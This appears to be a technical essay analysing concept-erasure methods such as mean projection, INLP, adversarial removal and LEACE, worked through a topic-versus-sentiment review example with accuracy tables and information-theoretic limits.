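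Kumar and colleagues count erasure as successful if the representation no longer contains features that would change if the concept changed, and the main-task features are intact. In the model, changing the topic of a review moves the review along b, so this standard requires deleting only b. That would leave sentiment accuracy at 97.7%, but a linear classifier could still use the remaining sentiment to identify the topic of 88% of the archive. Linear guardedness instead requires deleting b + ρa. The two projections differ whenever ρ is not zero, so an engineer who wants to remove topic has to choose between them.

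Deleting b also requires finding it, which an ordinary comparison of film reviews with kitchen reviews won't do. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes the direction in which a feature moves a representation from the direction that separates the two classes. These are the same if the feature is uncorrelated with all others, but can differ otherwise. In the ideal case, subtracting the representations of two texts that differ only in that feature gives the first direction, since everything the texts share cancels out. These pairs are easy to construct for some properties, such as whether a statement is affirmed or denied, but it is much less clear what the kitchen version of a film review would be.

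### Overlapping directions

Now suppose the labels are independent, as in the balanced Amazon benchmark, and a and b meet at an angle θ of less than 90 degrees, so that a·b = cos θ is positive. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses "entangled" for any two feature directions that are not at right angles. Moving a representation along one of them also changes its value along the other. The paper cites an experiment in which pushing a language model towards positive sentiment also made it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

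With independent labels, the difference between the topic averages is exactly 2b. Deleting b removes the part of a that lies along b and leaves a vector of length sin θ. The remaining signal is

s·sin θ + noise,

which is weaker than before but has no topic mixed in. For a·b = 0.6, sin θ is 0.8, and the accuracy is 94.5%.

This is an improvement for a frozen classifier that computes a·x. Before the projection, its score was s + 0.6t plus noise, so positive film reviews averaged 1.6 but positive kitchen reviews only 0.4. It classified 89.4% of the reviews correctly. The projection removes the topic term, and that helps more than the weaker signal hurts. A classifier fitted by least squares on the original vectors has less to gain, because it can learn to avoid most of the topic term by itself:

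| a·b | Frozen a·x, before | Refitted, before | Frozen or refitted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.7% | 97.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.6 | 89.4% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 82.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% |
| 0.95 | 77.0% | 84.0% | 73.4% |

The projection helps the frozen classifier until a·b reaches about 0.92. Erasure lowers the refitted classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point at 0.6 and by more than ten at 0.95. Overlap alone is therefore often harmless, and is a concern only when the two directions nearly coincide. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because in 768 dimensions, the size of BERT's representations, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of around 0.04.

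Large measured overlaps are nevertheless common, and they can be misleading. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) measures entanglement by the cosine between two concept vectors, which are directions estimated from labelled examples. It treats values near 1 as entanglement and values near 0 as independence. But the estimates inherit the correlations in the examples. In the archive with ρ = 0.8, the difference between positive and negative averages is 2(a + ρb), and the difference between topic averages is 2(b + ρa). The cosine between these two is

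2ρ / (1 + ρ²) = 1.6 / 1.64 = 0.98,

although a and b are at right angles. With equal numbers of all four kinds of review, the same calculation would give zero.

A known case in images may be of this type. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes concept vectors for "beard" and "necktie" estimated from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Beards and neckties appear almost only in pictures of men, and the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Moving a generative model's representation along the "necktie" vector also added facial hair such as a moustache. The cosine between the vectors does not show whether the model uses overlapping directions for the two concepts or the photographs merely fail to separate them. A similar question arises in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which suggests that sentiment and toxicity may be inherently entangled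 because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. But this correlation is between labels, and it need not produce overlapping directions in the representation.

If the topic and sentiment directions really have a cosine of 0.98 and the labels are independent, erasure leaves a faint sentiment signal with no topic mixed in, and less noisy representations would make it readable again. If the cosine comes from correlated labels, erasure leaves s − ρt, which would still contain topic even without the noise.

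The two conditions can also occur together. The difference between the topic averages is then still 2(b + ρa), and a review's remaining value is

sin θ · (s − ρt) / √(1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos θ) + noise.

Setting θ to 90 degrees gives the formula for correlated labels, and setting ρ to zero gives the formula for overlap. With ρ = 0.8 and a·b = 0.6, accuracy is 58% for reviews with matching labels and 96% for reviews without. The overlap lowers accuracy by only a few points in each group here, so the correlation is still the main cause of the loss.

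### Sentiment that depends on the topic

*Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early paper by Turney on classifying reviews, gives an example that neither calculation covers. The word "unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's steering, so a reader needs to know the topic to understand the opinion.

Suppose that a representation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the reviewer calls something unpredictable and −1 if the reviewer calls it predictable. The second is 1 for films and −1 for cars, so it equals t. Unpredictability is good in a film and bad in a car, which means that the first number equals s·t:

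| Review | Sentiment s | Representation (st, t) | After deleting topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, unpredictable plot | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Film, predictable plot | −1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car, unpredictable steering | −1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Car, predictable steering | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

If the four kinds of review are equally common, the average film review is (0, 1) and the average car review is (0, −1). The projection deletes the second number and leaves only s·t, which gives no information about s on its own. Praise for a film now has the same representation as criticism of a car. Topic and sentiment are independent in this example, so the engineer would not have foreseen the problem by checking the labels.

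The loss affects only some classifiers. A linear classifier fitted to all four kinds of review would find no sentiment even before the projection, because positive and negative reviews have the same average. A small neural network could multiply the two numbers. With noise of 0.5 in each number, their product gives the right sentiment for 95.6% of the reviews before the projection and 50% after it. An engineer who tests the projection only with linear sentiment classifiers would therefore see no change.

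A classifier trained only on film reviews fails differently. It learns that a high first number means praise, which is right for 97.7% of film reviews and 2.3% of car reviews. The projection changes neither figure, but it removes the information that would have let a more flexible classifier reverse the rule for car reviews.

*Sentiment Analysis* (2013), a survey of the field, gives an example of such a reversal. "Go read the book" recommends a book but criticizes a film. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Domain-Sensitive and Sentiment-Aware Word Embeddings*, used the Amazon reviews to estimate the probability that a word has the same meaning and sentiment in two categories. For "lightweight", the probability was 0.999 for books and DVDs but only 0.013 for DVDs and kitchen appliances. For "mysterious", it was 0.297 for books and electronics. The word can praise a novel, but it describes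 a fault when a telephone's caller display has "mysteriously" stopped working.

A word's sentiment can differ between communities, as it does between products. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (2016) estimates the sentiment of words in 250 Reddit forums. "Soft" was positive in a forum on women's perspectives and negative in a sports forum, while "crazy" and "insane" were negative in the women's forum but not in the sports forum. For the quarter of shared words with the strongest sentiment, the rank correlation between these two forums was 0.41, which means that about 70% of word pairs were in the same order in both. Some of the disagreement is probably estimation error, since the method infers each word's sentiment from a small set of starting words.

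It is harder to say how much of the sentiment in ordinary reviews depends on topic. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a later survey, notes that many words convey the same sentiment in most of their uses, such as "excellent" (positive) and "depression" (negative). Wang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon*, assume that words that change polarity are much rarer than words that keep it. They searched a general list of 6,789 sentiment words for those that change polarity in reviews of fridges, blenders and washing machines and in tweets about films. The list counts "cold" and "crush" as negative, but a fridge should keep things cold and a blender should crush ice. For each of the four topics, two experts confirmed that 12 to 15 of the 20 most strongly suspected words did change polarity.

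Wang and colleagues classified sentences by adding up the scores of their words. Correcting these few reversed words raised average accuracy from 61.35% to 79.33%, but they tested only sentences that contained at least one word from the detected lists, so the gain over all sentences must be smaller.

Results from Shi and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much reversed words matter for whole reviews. Their method gives a word separate vectors in two product categories when its meaning or sentiment differs between them. They compared it with a method that also learns from sentiment labels but gives each word one vector for both categories. A linear classifier on the averaged word vectors did better with the separate vectors in five of six pairs of categories. The average gain over all six pairs was about 1.6 percentage points, and the largest was 3.4, for DVDs and kitchen appliances.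 The two methods also differ in other ways, so reversed words may not account for all of the gain.

We would expect a small gain if most wording keeps its polarity. Suppose that stable wording contributes 0.8·s along one direction, topic-dependent wording contributes 0.6·st along a second, and topic itself varies along a third, with all three directions at right angles. A classifier that uses the topic reaches about 97% accuracy. Projecting out the topic makes the second direction useless and lowers accuracy to 94.5%.

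Words that occur in only one topic are less of a problem than words whose sentiment reverses between topics. Barnes and colleagues give "well-written" for books and "reliable" for electronics as examples of single-topic words. Suppose every book review contains either "well-written" or "dull", every electronics review contains either "reliable" or "broken", and the representation has one number for each word, in that order. If the four words are equally common, the topic averages differ along (1, 1, −1, −1). Sentiment varies along (1, −1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular, so deleting topic leaves sentiment intact. The engineer still needs labelled reviews from both categories, because book reviews contain no evidence about "reliable".

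Topic can also change what a negative word implies about the author's verdict. Turney scored phrases by how much more often they appeared near "excellent" than near "poor" on the web, and averaged the scores over each review. This classified 84% of car reviews correctly but only 66% of film reviews. In a five-star review of *The Matrix*, the phrase "more evil" scored strongly negative, although the reviewer was admiring a character. Film reviews scored too low overall, but adding a constant to their scores did not improve accuracy. Turney suggests this is because bad reviews also mention pleasant scenes. A constant corrects a difference between topic averages, which is the only kind of topic effect that mean projection detects. Here the topic had also changed how wording related to the verdict.

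Reversals may be less of a problem for modern language models than for methods that average fixed word vectors. A language model processes "unpredictable" together with "steering" and can compute the sentiment of the phrase before anyone extracts a representation. If s has its own direction by then, deleting topic no longer makes it unreadable. Whether s has its own direction may depend on which layer the engineer takes the vectors from.

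*Negative Before Positive* (2026) tests whether a score computed from a model's output changes sign when the sentiment of a text changes but its topic stays fixed. The score did so in 69% of cases for a Llama model with one billion parameters, and in 80% and 85% for two somewhat larger Qwen models, against a chance rate of 50%. These results show that the output responds to more than topic, but they don't establish the paper's conclusion that the models encode sentiment as a separable internal variable. When the topic is fixed, s·t changes sign whenever s does, so a model that represented only s·t and t could also pass the test. Distinguishing these possibilities would require deleting the topic direction and checking whether the model still judged "unpredictable" correctly for both films and cars.

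## What happens when the projection is repeated

Mean projection removes one direction, whereas INLP keeps removing directions until no linear probe can predict topic better than always guessing the same topic. When topic and sentiment labels are correlated, this can remove far more sentiment information than a single projection does.

The model x = s·a + t·b + noise is enough to show the effect. Let a and b again be at right angles, with noise of 0.5 and the archive's correlation of ρ = 0.8. A topic probe fitted by least squares has weights along a and b in the ratio 0.20 to 0.61. It gives some weight to sentiment because noise blurs the topic value, and a review's sentiment helps with the doubtful cases. After INLP deletes this direction, a review's remaining value in the plane of a and b is

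0.95s − 0.31t + noise.

A frozen classifier that computes a·x still classifies 90.9% of the archive correctly, down from 97.7%. But a new probe can identify the topic of 81.0% of the reviews from this value, mainly because most positive reviews are about films. INLP therefore runs a second round, which deletes the only direction left in the plane, and sentiment accuracy drops to 50%.

| ρ | Sentiment after mean projection | Sentiment after one INLP round | Topic after one INLP round | Sentiment after two INLP rounds |
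|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50.0% | INLP has stopped |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | 97.6% | 59.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 96.6% | 72.2% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 66.0% | 90.9% | 81.0% | 50% |

The first round of INLP does less harm than mean projection, but it leaves some information about topic. The covariance between topic and the remaining value is proportional to ρ(1 − ρ²), which is positive for every ρ between 0 and 1. Even a weak correlation therefore leads to a second round, which removes the remaining information about sentiment. Real representations probably spread sentiment over more than one direction, in which case losing all of it would take more rounds.

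In this model, noise makes it possible for the probe to improve its accuracy by using sentiment. The proof by Kumar and colleagues mentioned earlier covers probes whose accuracy would not improve this way.

### Why a topic probe gives weight to sentiment

The proof concerns maximum-margin probes, which separate the two classes with the largest possible margin. The margin is the distance from the probe's boundary, where its score is zero, to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without regularization approaches the same direction if the classes are separable and training continues long enough, so the result is also relevant to ordinary probes.

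Kumar and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions:

1. The encoder, the network that computes the representations, is frozen. Its output consists of two separate lists of numbers, one that changes with the concept and one that belongs to the main task.
2. The concept features alone separate the concept labels perfectly with a linear boundary.
3. Consider the best probe that uses only the concept features, and the examples nearest to its boundary, called its margin points. A linear boundary in the main-task features separates these points by concept label.
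4. The representations are centred on zero, and the probe has no constant.

Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe for the concept always gives some weight to the main-task features.

To see why, imagine a sheet of graph paper with sentiment on the horizontal axis and topic on the vertical axis. Film reviews lie above the horizontal axis and kitchen reviews below it, so that axis is the boundary of a clean probe, one that uses only topic. The nearest reviews are a positive film review at (1, 1) and a negative kitchen review at (−1, −1). A negative film review at (−1, 3) and a positive kitchen review at (1, −3) lie further away. Now turn the boundary clockwise around the origin. It moves away from the two nearest reviews and towards the two distant ones, which have room to spare. At 45 degrees all four are equally far from it:

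| Review | (Sentiment, topic) | Distance from clean boundary | Distance after 45° turn | After deleting the tilted probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, positive | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Film, negative | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |
| Kitchen, positive | (1, −3) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
| Kitchen, negative | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |

Both probes classify every review correctly, but the tilted one has the larger margin. It weights sentiment and topic equally.

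The general proof also starts from the clean probe and tilts it slightly. Suppose the margin points lie at distance 1 from the clean boundary, and their sentiment values separate the topics by a distance β on each side. After a tilt of angle φ, their distance from the boundary is

cos φ + β sin φ.

For a small angle φ, the first term falls by only about φ²/2, while the second grows by about βφ. A small enough tilt therefore moves the margin points further from the boundary, and the other examples start far enough away to stay outside the new margin.

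The lemma guarantees a nonzero weight on sentiment but does not determine its size. If β is 0.1, the best tilt for the margin points is about 6 degrees. The probe's weight on sentiment is then only a tenth of its weight on topic, so deleting the probe's direction would do little damage.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the third assumption is necessary when the concept feature is a single number. In the example, one more negative film review at (−1, 1) would keep the probe clean, because any clockwise turn would bring the boundary closer to it. A large archive would probably contain such a review, but sentiment may also occupy many numbers. If those numbers outnumber the margin points, some weighted sum of them will almost always separate the points by topic, whatever their sentiment labels are.

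Sentiment can be lost even when it is uncorrelated with topic, as in the table, which contains one review of each kind. The topic averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection would delete only the vertical direction and leave sentiment untouched. The maximum-margin probe goes wrong because it depends on where the few reviews nearest the boundary lie.

### What the theorem proves about each round

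Theorem 3.2 in the same paper follows the tilted probe through INLP. Write the probe's weights, scaled to a total length of 1, as w_m for the main-task features z_m and w_p for the concept features z_p. The probe's score is c = w_m·z_m + w_p·z_p, and the first projection gives the new features

z_m′ = z_m − c·w_m
z_p′ = z_p − c·w_p.

Since c depends on both kinds of feature, each new list depends partly on the other kind. In the example, the new sentiment value is the old sentiment value minus the old topic value, divided by two. A frozen classifier that reads sentiment now gives the two matching reviews a score of 0, so it can't tell praise for a film from criticism of a frying pan. Another positive film review at (1, 2) would go from a score of 1 to −0.5, and the classifier would call it negative.

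The theorem also covers the case in which the probe gives no weight to the concept features. INLP then damages the main task and leaves the concept unchanged. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because a probe using only main-task features would have to predict the concept perfectly and with a larger margin than any probe that uses the concept features.

Later rounds can't undo the mixing. The positive film review and the negative kitchen review both lie at (0, 0) after the first projection, and no matrix can send the same vector to two different places. Kumar and colleagues derive this from the fact that a projection matrix has no inverse. But the ideal projection, which deletes only topic, has no inverse either, so that fact alone doesn't show that projection harms the main task. The harm arises because w_m is not zero. Two reviews that differ by exactly the deleted direction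 become identical even though their main-task features differ by w_m. Each round removes only one direction, so a main task spread over many directions may survive several rounds.

The second part of the theorem describes the long run. By Pythagoras's theorem, a projection along the unit direction wₖ shortens a representation according to

‖new z‖² = ‖old z‖² − (wₖ·old z)².

The vector keeps shrinking if each new probe finds a direction outside those already deleted and the representation has a component along it. After enough rounds, the vector retains no information about either the concept or the main task.

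A representation with 768 numbers would vanish completely only after 768 rounds, each removing a new direction. Kumar and colleagues ran about 20 rounds on representations of real texts, which grew shorter but did not approach zero. They suggest that the remaining length came from features that were not removed because they were unrelated to the concept. Main-task accuracy collapsed while the vectors were still far from zero.

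### Experiments on a classifier that ignores the concept

It is usually hard to tell whether INLP has removed the right features. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained each classifier only on examples with the same concept label, such as tweets by women, so that the concept could not help with the main task. They then froze the classifier and applied INLP to its representations. If INLP removes only the concept, the classifier's accuracy should stay the same.

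The researchers used four datasets. For the synthetic task, they built sentences from ten number words, such as "fifteen", or ten other words, such as "cloud" and "eraser". The main task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length, which they increased by adding the word "pad" ten times. In MultiNLI, the main task was to decide whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, and the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never", which is known to accompany contradictions. In Twitter-PAN16, the main task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. Twitter-AAE is closest to the retailer's problem because its main task was sentiment. The concept was the author's race, which an automatic method inferred from dialect and location.

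Kumar and colleagues varied the correlation by changing the mix of examples. Their measure κ is the share of examples in which the two labels match, so 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The retailer's archive has κ = 0.9. For the real datasets they drew 10,000 examples each and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. For the synthetic task they used 1,000 sentences and added up the GloVe vectors of the words. After about 20 rounds of INLP, the frozen classifiers performed as follows:

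| Dataset | Main task | Concept | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Number words | Sentence length | 50% at every κ |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | Negation words | 50% at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Mention of a user | Gender | Below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Race | Below 60% at every κ above 0.5 |

Chance is 50% in each case. On the synthetic task, accuracy fell faster when κ was higher. BERT and RoBERTa gave similar results. On MultiNLI, the results at κ = 0.5 differed from those at all higher values, as the two-direction model predicts for an erasure method that continues as long as it can detect the concept through the main task.

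The real datasets are a harsher test than Lemma 3.1 describes, because the lemma assumes that the concept is easy to find from its own features. In the experiments, fine-tuning on one concept value had apparently removed the concept from the representation. When κ was 0.5, the first probe for the concept was right only 50% of the time. At higher values of κ, the probe's accuracy rose in step with the correlation because it could predict the concept from the main task, so INLP had little to delete except main-task information. An encoder fine-tuned for a single yes-or-no question may also hold the answer in very few directions, which would make it easy to destroy. Embeddings from a general-purpose model would normally contain topic, so the loss of sentiment might be slower.

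The synthetic task is closer to the lemma. The concept and the main task could each be predicted with 100% accuracy from their own features, but the classifier still collapsed, even at κ = 0.5, where correlation between the labels can't explain it. Each representation had only 100 numbers and the training set had only 800 sentences, so once the real signal for length was gone, later probes may have fitted chance patterns, and projecting those out may have removed useful directions too. INLP's stopping rule might have prevented that.

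### Stopping early and refitting

*Null It Out* also suggests stopping when main-task accuracy begins to fall. Kumar and colleagues tested this on the synthetic task, where they could add or remove the padding and measure how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. Stopping there therefore left a classifier that depended on length, the concept INLP was supposed to remove.

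Mixing explains this. After the first few rounds, the main-task value contains some of the concept, but too little to move many examples across the decision boundary, so accuracy can remain high even though the scores already depend on the concept.

When Kumar and colleagues refitted the main-task classifier after every round, accuracy fell less than with a frozen classifier, but it still dropped by more than 20% on the synthetic task, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE when κ was above 0.8. On the synthetic task at κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped after about nine rounds instead of seven, and changing sentence length then moved the predicted probability by about 10 points. A refitted classifier can make the best use of the directions that remain, so its loss of accuracy is better evidence that the information itself had become harder to read.

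These experiments also show that a fall in accuracy after INLP does not prove that a classifier used the concept. In amnesic probing, researchers infer that the classifier used the concept from such a fall.

### Two checks for an erasure method

Kumar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing an erasure method first apply it to a clean classifier. If the resulting classifier uses the concept, the method has failed. The check requires no knowledge of which directions represent the concept. Mean projection fails this check in the retailer's archive because the projection makes the classifier a·x depend on topic.

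Their second check is a number, the spuriousness score, for any main-task classifier f:

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(S_min) / Acc*(S_min)|.

S_min is the set of examples that break the correlation. For the retailer, these are the negative film reviews and the positive kitchen reviews. Acc_f is the accuracy of f on S_min, and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. A classifier that relies on topic does badly on S_min, so its score rises above zero.

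On the synthetic task, Kumar and colleagues compared the score with the effect of editing the text. The correlation between the two measures was 0.83 with 10% of labels flipped at random and 0.95 with 30% flipped. Judging by the reported significance levels, each correlation seems to be based on only six data points, probably one for each level of κ.

The score covers only reviews that break the pattern, so it misses any errors that projection causes on reviews that match it. In the model at ρ = 0.8, a clean classifier is right for 97.7% of the reviews that break the pattern, and a classifier fitted to the unaltered archive is right for 89.9%, which gives the fitted classifier a score of 0.08. After mean projection, accuracy on these reviews rises to 99.8% and the score improves to 0.02. But this gain comes from overcorrecting for topic, and the classifier now gets 37.7% of the matching reviews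 wrong. An engineer should therefore report accuracy for all four combinations of topic and sentiment.

A clean classifier is also harder to build for topic than for sentence length. Training only on film reviews keeps the classifier from using topic, but it also provides no data on words that occur only in kitchen reviews. Low accuracy on kitchen reviews could then come from missing vocabulary, so the comparison with Acc* would not isolate the use of topic.

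### Adversarial removal

Some methods remove the concept during training instead of projecting it out afterwards. In adversarial removal, a probe is trained to predict the concept, while the encoder is trained to support the main task and make the probe's predictions worse. Kumar and colleagues prove that this objective can't reliably select the right encoder. In their linear setting, some encoder that retains the concept gives the same probe accuracy as the ideal encoder and a larger margin on the main task. Under stronger assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, the combined objective also favors the encoder that retains the concept. In the experiments, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it didn't significantly reduce the score on the Twitter datasets. It also raised the score of classifiers that hadn't relied on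 the concept before. The probe's accuracy didn't show whether removal had succeeded, because it stopped falling near κ, the accuracy that main-task features alone would allow. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did reduce dependence on the concept in the synthetic task.

### The reply that erasure is about correlation

Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and RLACE papers, responded to the criticism in an online discussion. Ravfogel agreed that both methods rest on correlation and are not causal, and said the team had already acknowledged this in other work, including *Amnesic Probing*. Ravfogel also agreed that one can construct cases in which INLP's subspace differs substantially from the true one, but maintained that the methods work in practice and that there are ways to test how robust a subspace is.

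The disagreement over INLP comes partly from the two standards compared earlier. Kumar and colleagues use the causal standard, under which a method should remove only the features that change when the concept changes. INLP is designed for linear guardedness, so the criticism that it does not remove the concept correctly matters only to someone who needs the causal standard.

The retailer's engineer does need it, since the purpose of deleting topic is to keep sentiment. For that purpose, the reply does not undermine the main findings. The lemma and the theorem hold regardless of what INLP was intended to do. The loss of main-task accuracy and the change in predictions after editing a sentence's length are direct measurements that don't depend on identifying the true concept subspace. Ravfogel's point about practice is harder to assess because the comment includes no figures for correlated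 data, but it is consistent with the results on MultiNLI at κ = 0.5, where INLP did not reduce the classifier to chance.

The theorem proves that INLP destroys all main-task information, but only if the probes keep finding new directions until none are left. On real text, accuracy collapsed even at a correlation as weak as κ = 0.6, but the concept was largely absent from those encoders to begin with.

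Kumar and colleagues also conjecture that any method based on probes will fail in similar ways. Whether this holds for the choice of direction depends on the kind of probe. Ravfogel recounts that the work on RLACE began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal, which turned out to be false for classification. RLACE, mean projection and LEACE need only one deletion for a two-valued concept, so they avoid the second round that eliminated sentiment in the model. Mean projection and LEACE also don't depend on a few margin points. But in the retailer's archive, where the labels are correlated, even one deletion removes much of the sentiment.

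## The loss that no erasure method can avoid

A better method could have saved some of the sentiment lost in the earlier examples. INLP's later rounds, for instance, delete more directions than linear guardedness requires. But mean projection deletes only the one required direction, and it still lowers sentiment accuracy in the retailer's archive from 97.7% to 66.0%. Part of this loss is unavoidable when hiding topic, because the topic of most reviews in the archive can be predicted from their sentiment. How much sentiment a representation can keep depends on how strongly topic and sentiment are correlated, and on whether the engineer wants to hide topic from all classifiers or only from linear ones.

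### Hiding topic from every classifier

The strictest goal is to make the erased representation r statistically independent of the topic t. Film reviews and kitchen reviews then have the same distribution of r, so no classifier can use r to tell them apart.

Information theory gives a limit on how much such an r can reveal about sentiment s. The entropy H(s) is the uncertainty about s, which is 1 bit if positive and negative reviews are equally common. H(s | t) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the topic. The mutual information I(r; s) is the amount by which knowing r reduces the uncertainty about s. The derivation has four steps:

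1. r tells us at least as much about sentiment and topic together as about sentiment alone, so I(r; s) ≤ I(r; s, t).
2. By the chain rule, I(r; s, t) = I(r; t) + I(r; s | t).
3. Because r is independent of topic, I(r; t) = 0.
4. r can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so I(r; s | t) ≤ H(s | t).

Together these give

I(r; s) ≤ H(s | t).

If sentiment and topic match in 90% of reviews, the entropy of sentiment given topic is H(s | t) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. After topic is fully erased, at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of information about sentiment can remain.

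The true limit for the archive is lower still. Since r has the same distribution in both topics, we can pair each of the 1,000 film reviews with a kitchen review that has the same r. There are 900 positive film reviews but only 100 positive kitchen reviews, so at least 800 pairs combine a positive film review with a negative kitchen review. A classifier that uses only r gives both reviews in each of these pairs the same label, so it gets one wrong. That makes at least 800 mistakes in 2,000 reviews, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. Each of these pairs also leaves one bit of uncertainty about sentiment, so r keeps at most 0.2 bits of information about sentiment.

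A representation with only three values reaches both limits:

| Value of r | Film, positive | Film, negative | Kitchen, positive | Kitchen, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Each topic has 100 reviews with value A, 800 with B and 100 with C, so r gives no information about topic. All reviews with value A are positive and all those with C are negative, but those with B are half positive and half negative. Someone who also knows the topic gets the full 0.47 bits, because B means "positive" for a film and "negative" for a frying pan.

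### Hiding topic from linear classifiers only

Linear guardedness is a weaker goal, because it requires only that r be uncorrelated with topic. Let s and t again be 1 or −1, with both values equally common, and let ρ be their correlation. We can write

s = ρt + e,

where e is uncorrelated with t and has variance 1 − ρ². A linear prediction of sentiment, ŝ = w·r + b, is also uncorrelated with t, because every number in r is. The covariance of ŝ with s is therefore its covariance with e alone, which can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

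Cov(ŝ, s) = Cov(ŝ, e) ≤ sd(ŝ) · √(1 − ρ²).

Since s has standard deviation 1, dividing by sd(ŝ) gives

correlation of ŝ with s ≤ √(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.8 the limit is 0.6, so a linear prediction can account for at most 36% of the variance in sentiment. In the model x = s·a + t·b + noise, mean projection leaves a multiple of s − ρt plus noise. Without noise, the correlation between this value and sentiment equals the limit. With the noise of 0.5 used earlier, the correlation is 0.41.

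Limiting how strongly a feature correlates with sentiment doesn't limit how accurately it can predict sentiment. Without noise, s − 0.8t is 0.2 for positive film reviews, 1.8 for positive kitchen reviews, −0.2 for negative kitchen reviews and −1.8 for negative film reviews, so its sign always gives the right sentiment. But a nonlinear classifier can also use these four values to identify every review's topic. Linear erasure can exceed the 60% ceiling, as mean projection did with 66.0%, only because it doesn't hide topic completely.

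| ρ | Share of matching labels | H(s \| t), in bits | Most information in r alone, in bits | Best accuracy if r is independent of topic | Highest correlation if r is uncorrelated with topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.8 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.81 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.29 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.44 |
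| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

### The data on which the limits hold

These limits apply only to the data distribution on which r hides the topic. Suppose the engineer keeps using the three-value representation next year, when half of the reviews in each category are positive. Suppose also that positive film reviews and negative kitchen reviews are divided among the values in the same proportions as before. Sentiment accuracy rises to 78%, well above 60%. But 90% of the reviews with value A now come from the kitchen category, and a classifier can identify the topic of 72% of all reviews. The representation no longer hides the topic, so the limits don't apply.

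If topic and sentiment are unrelated in the data, as in the Amazon benchmark, the limits allow all of the sentiment to be preserved. Any loss must come from the method or from how the model represents the texts.

The pairing argument also applies to domain adaptation, which studies transfers like the retailer's from film reviews to kitchen reviews. A common approach is to learn a domain-invariant representation, one with the same distribution in both domains. Here the domains are the topics, so such a representation is independent of topic. In the archive, the error rates on film and kitchen reviews must then add up to at least 80%. A classifier that gets every film review right therefore gets at least 80% of the kitchen reviews wrong. The engineer has no kitchen labels, so these errors will go unnoticed.

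This limit disappears when both categories have the same share of positive reviews, but the classifier may still fail to transfer. In the earlier example of unpredictable films and cars, the number left after deleting topic had the same distribution in both categories, yet a classifier trained on films failed on cars. Matching distributions help only if the same r also indicates the same sentiment in both categories.

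### A proof that claims too much

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim a far more general limit in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* They want to remove harmful concepts from language models without damaging harmless abilities, and they present a theorem that this is impossible in nonlinear settings. They assume only that the representation has finite variance and is statistically dependent on the concept. According to the theorem, a constant function changes the representations least among all functions r(x) that are independent of the concept. A constant function gives every input the same vector, so it erases everything.

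A small example contradicts this. Let x = (s, t), where sentiment s and topic t are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Replacing x with the best constant, (0, 0), moves it an average squared distance of 2. Deleting only topic gives (s, 0), which is independent of topic, keeps all of the sentiment and moves x an average squared distance of only 1.

The proof treats one term incorrectly. Yang and colleagues argue that if r(x) is independent of the concept, it must be constant once the concept is known. Independence means only that its distribution is the same for every value of the concept, so it can still vary, as s does among film reviews in the example. The theorem is therefore false as stated, although this does not affect their experiments with a training method that makes models reason explicitly about harmful concepts. How much information worth keeping must be lost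 in erasure depends on how strongly that information is related to the concept, and the theorem has no assumption about that.

### Nonlinear erasure with a projection

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to hide concepts from nonlinear classifiers using an orthogonal projection. The engineer chooses how many directions to keep, and the method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes the distributions of the concept classes as similar as possible. It does this by minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that compares averages of many nonlinear functions of the data. With the Gaussian kernels they used, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. A "cascaded" version first removes the linear information with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

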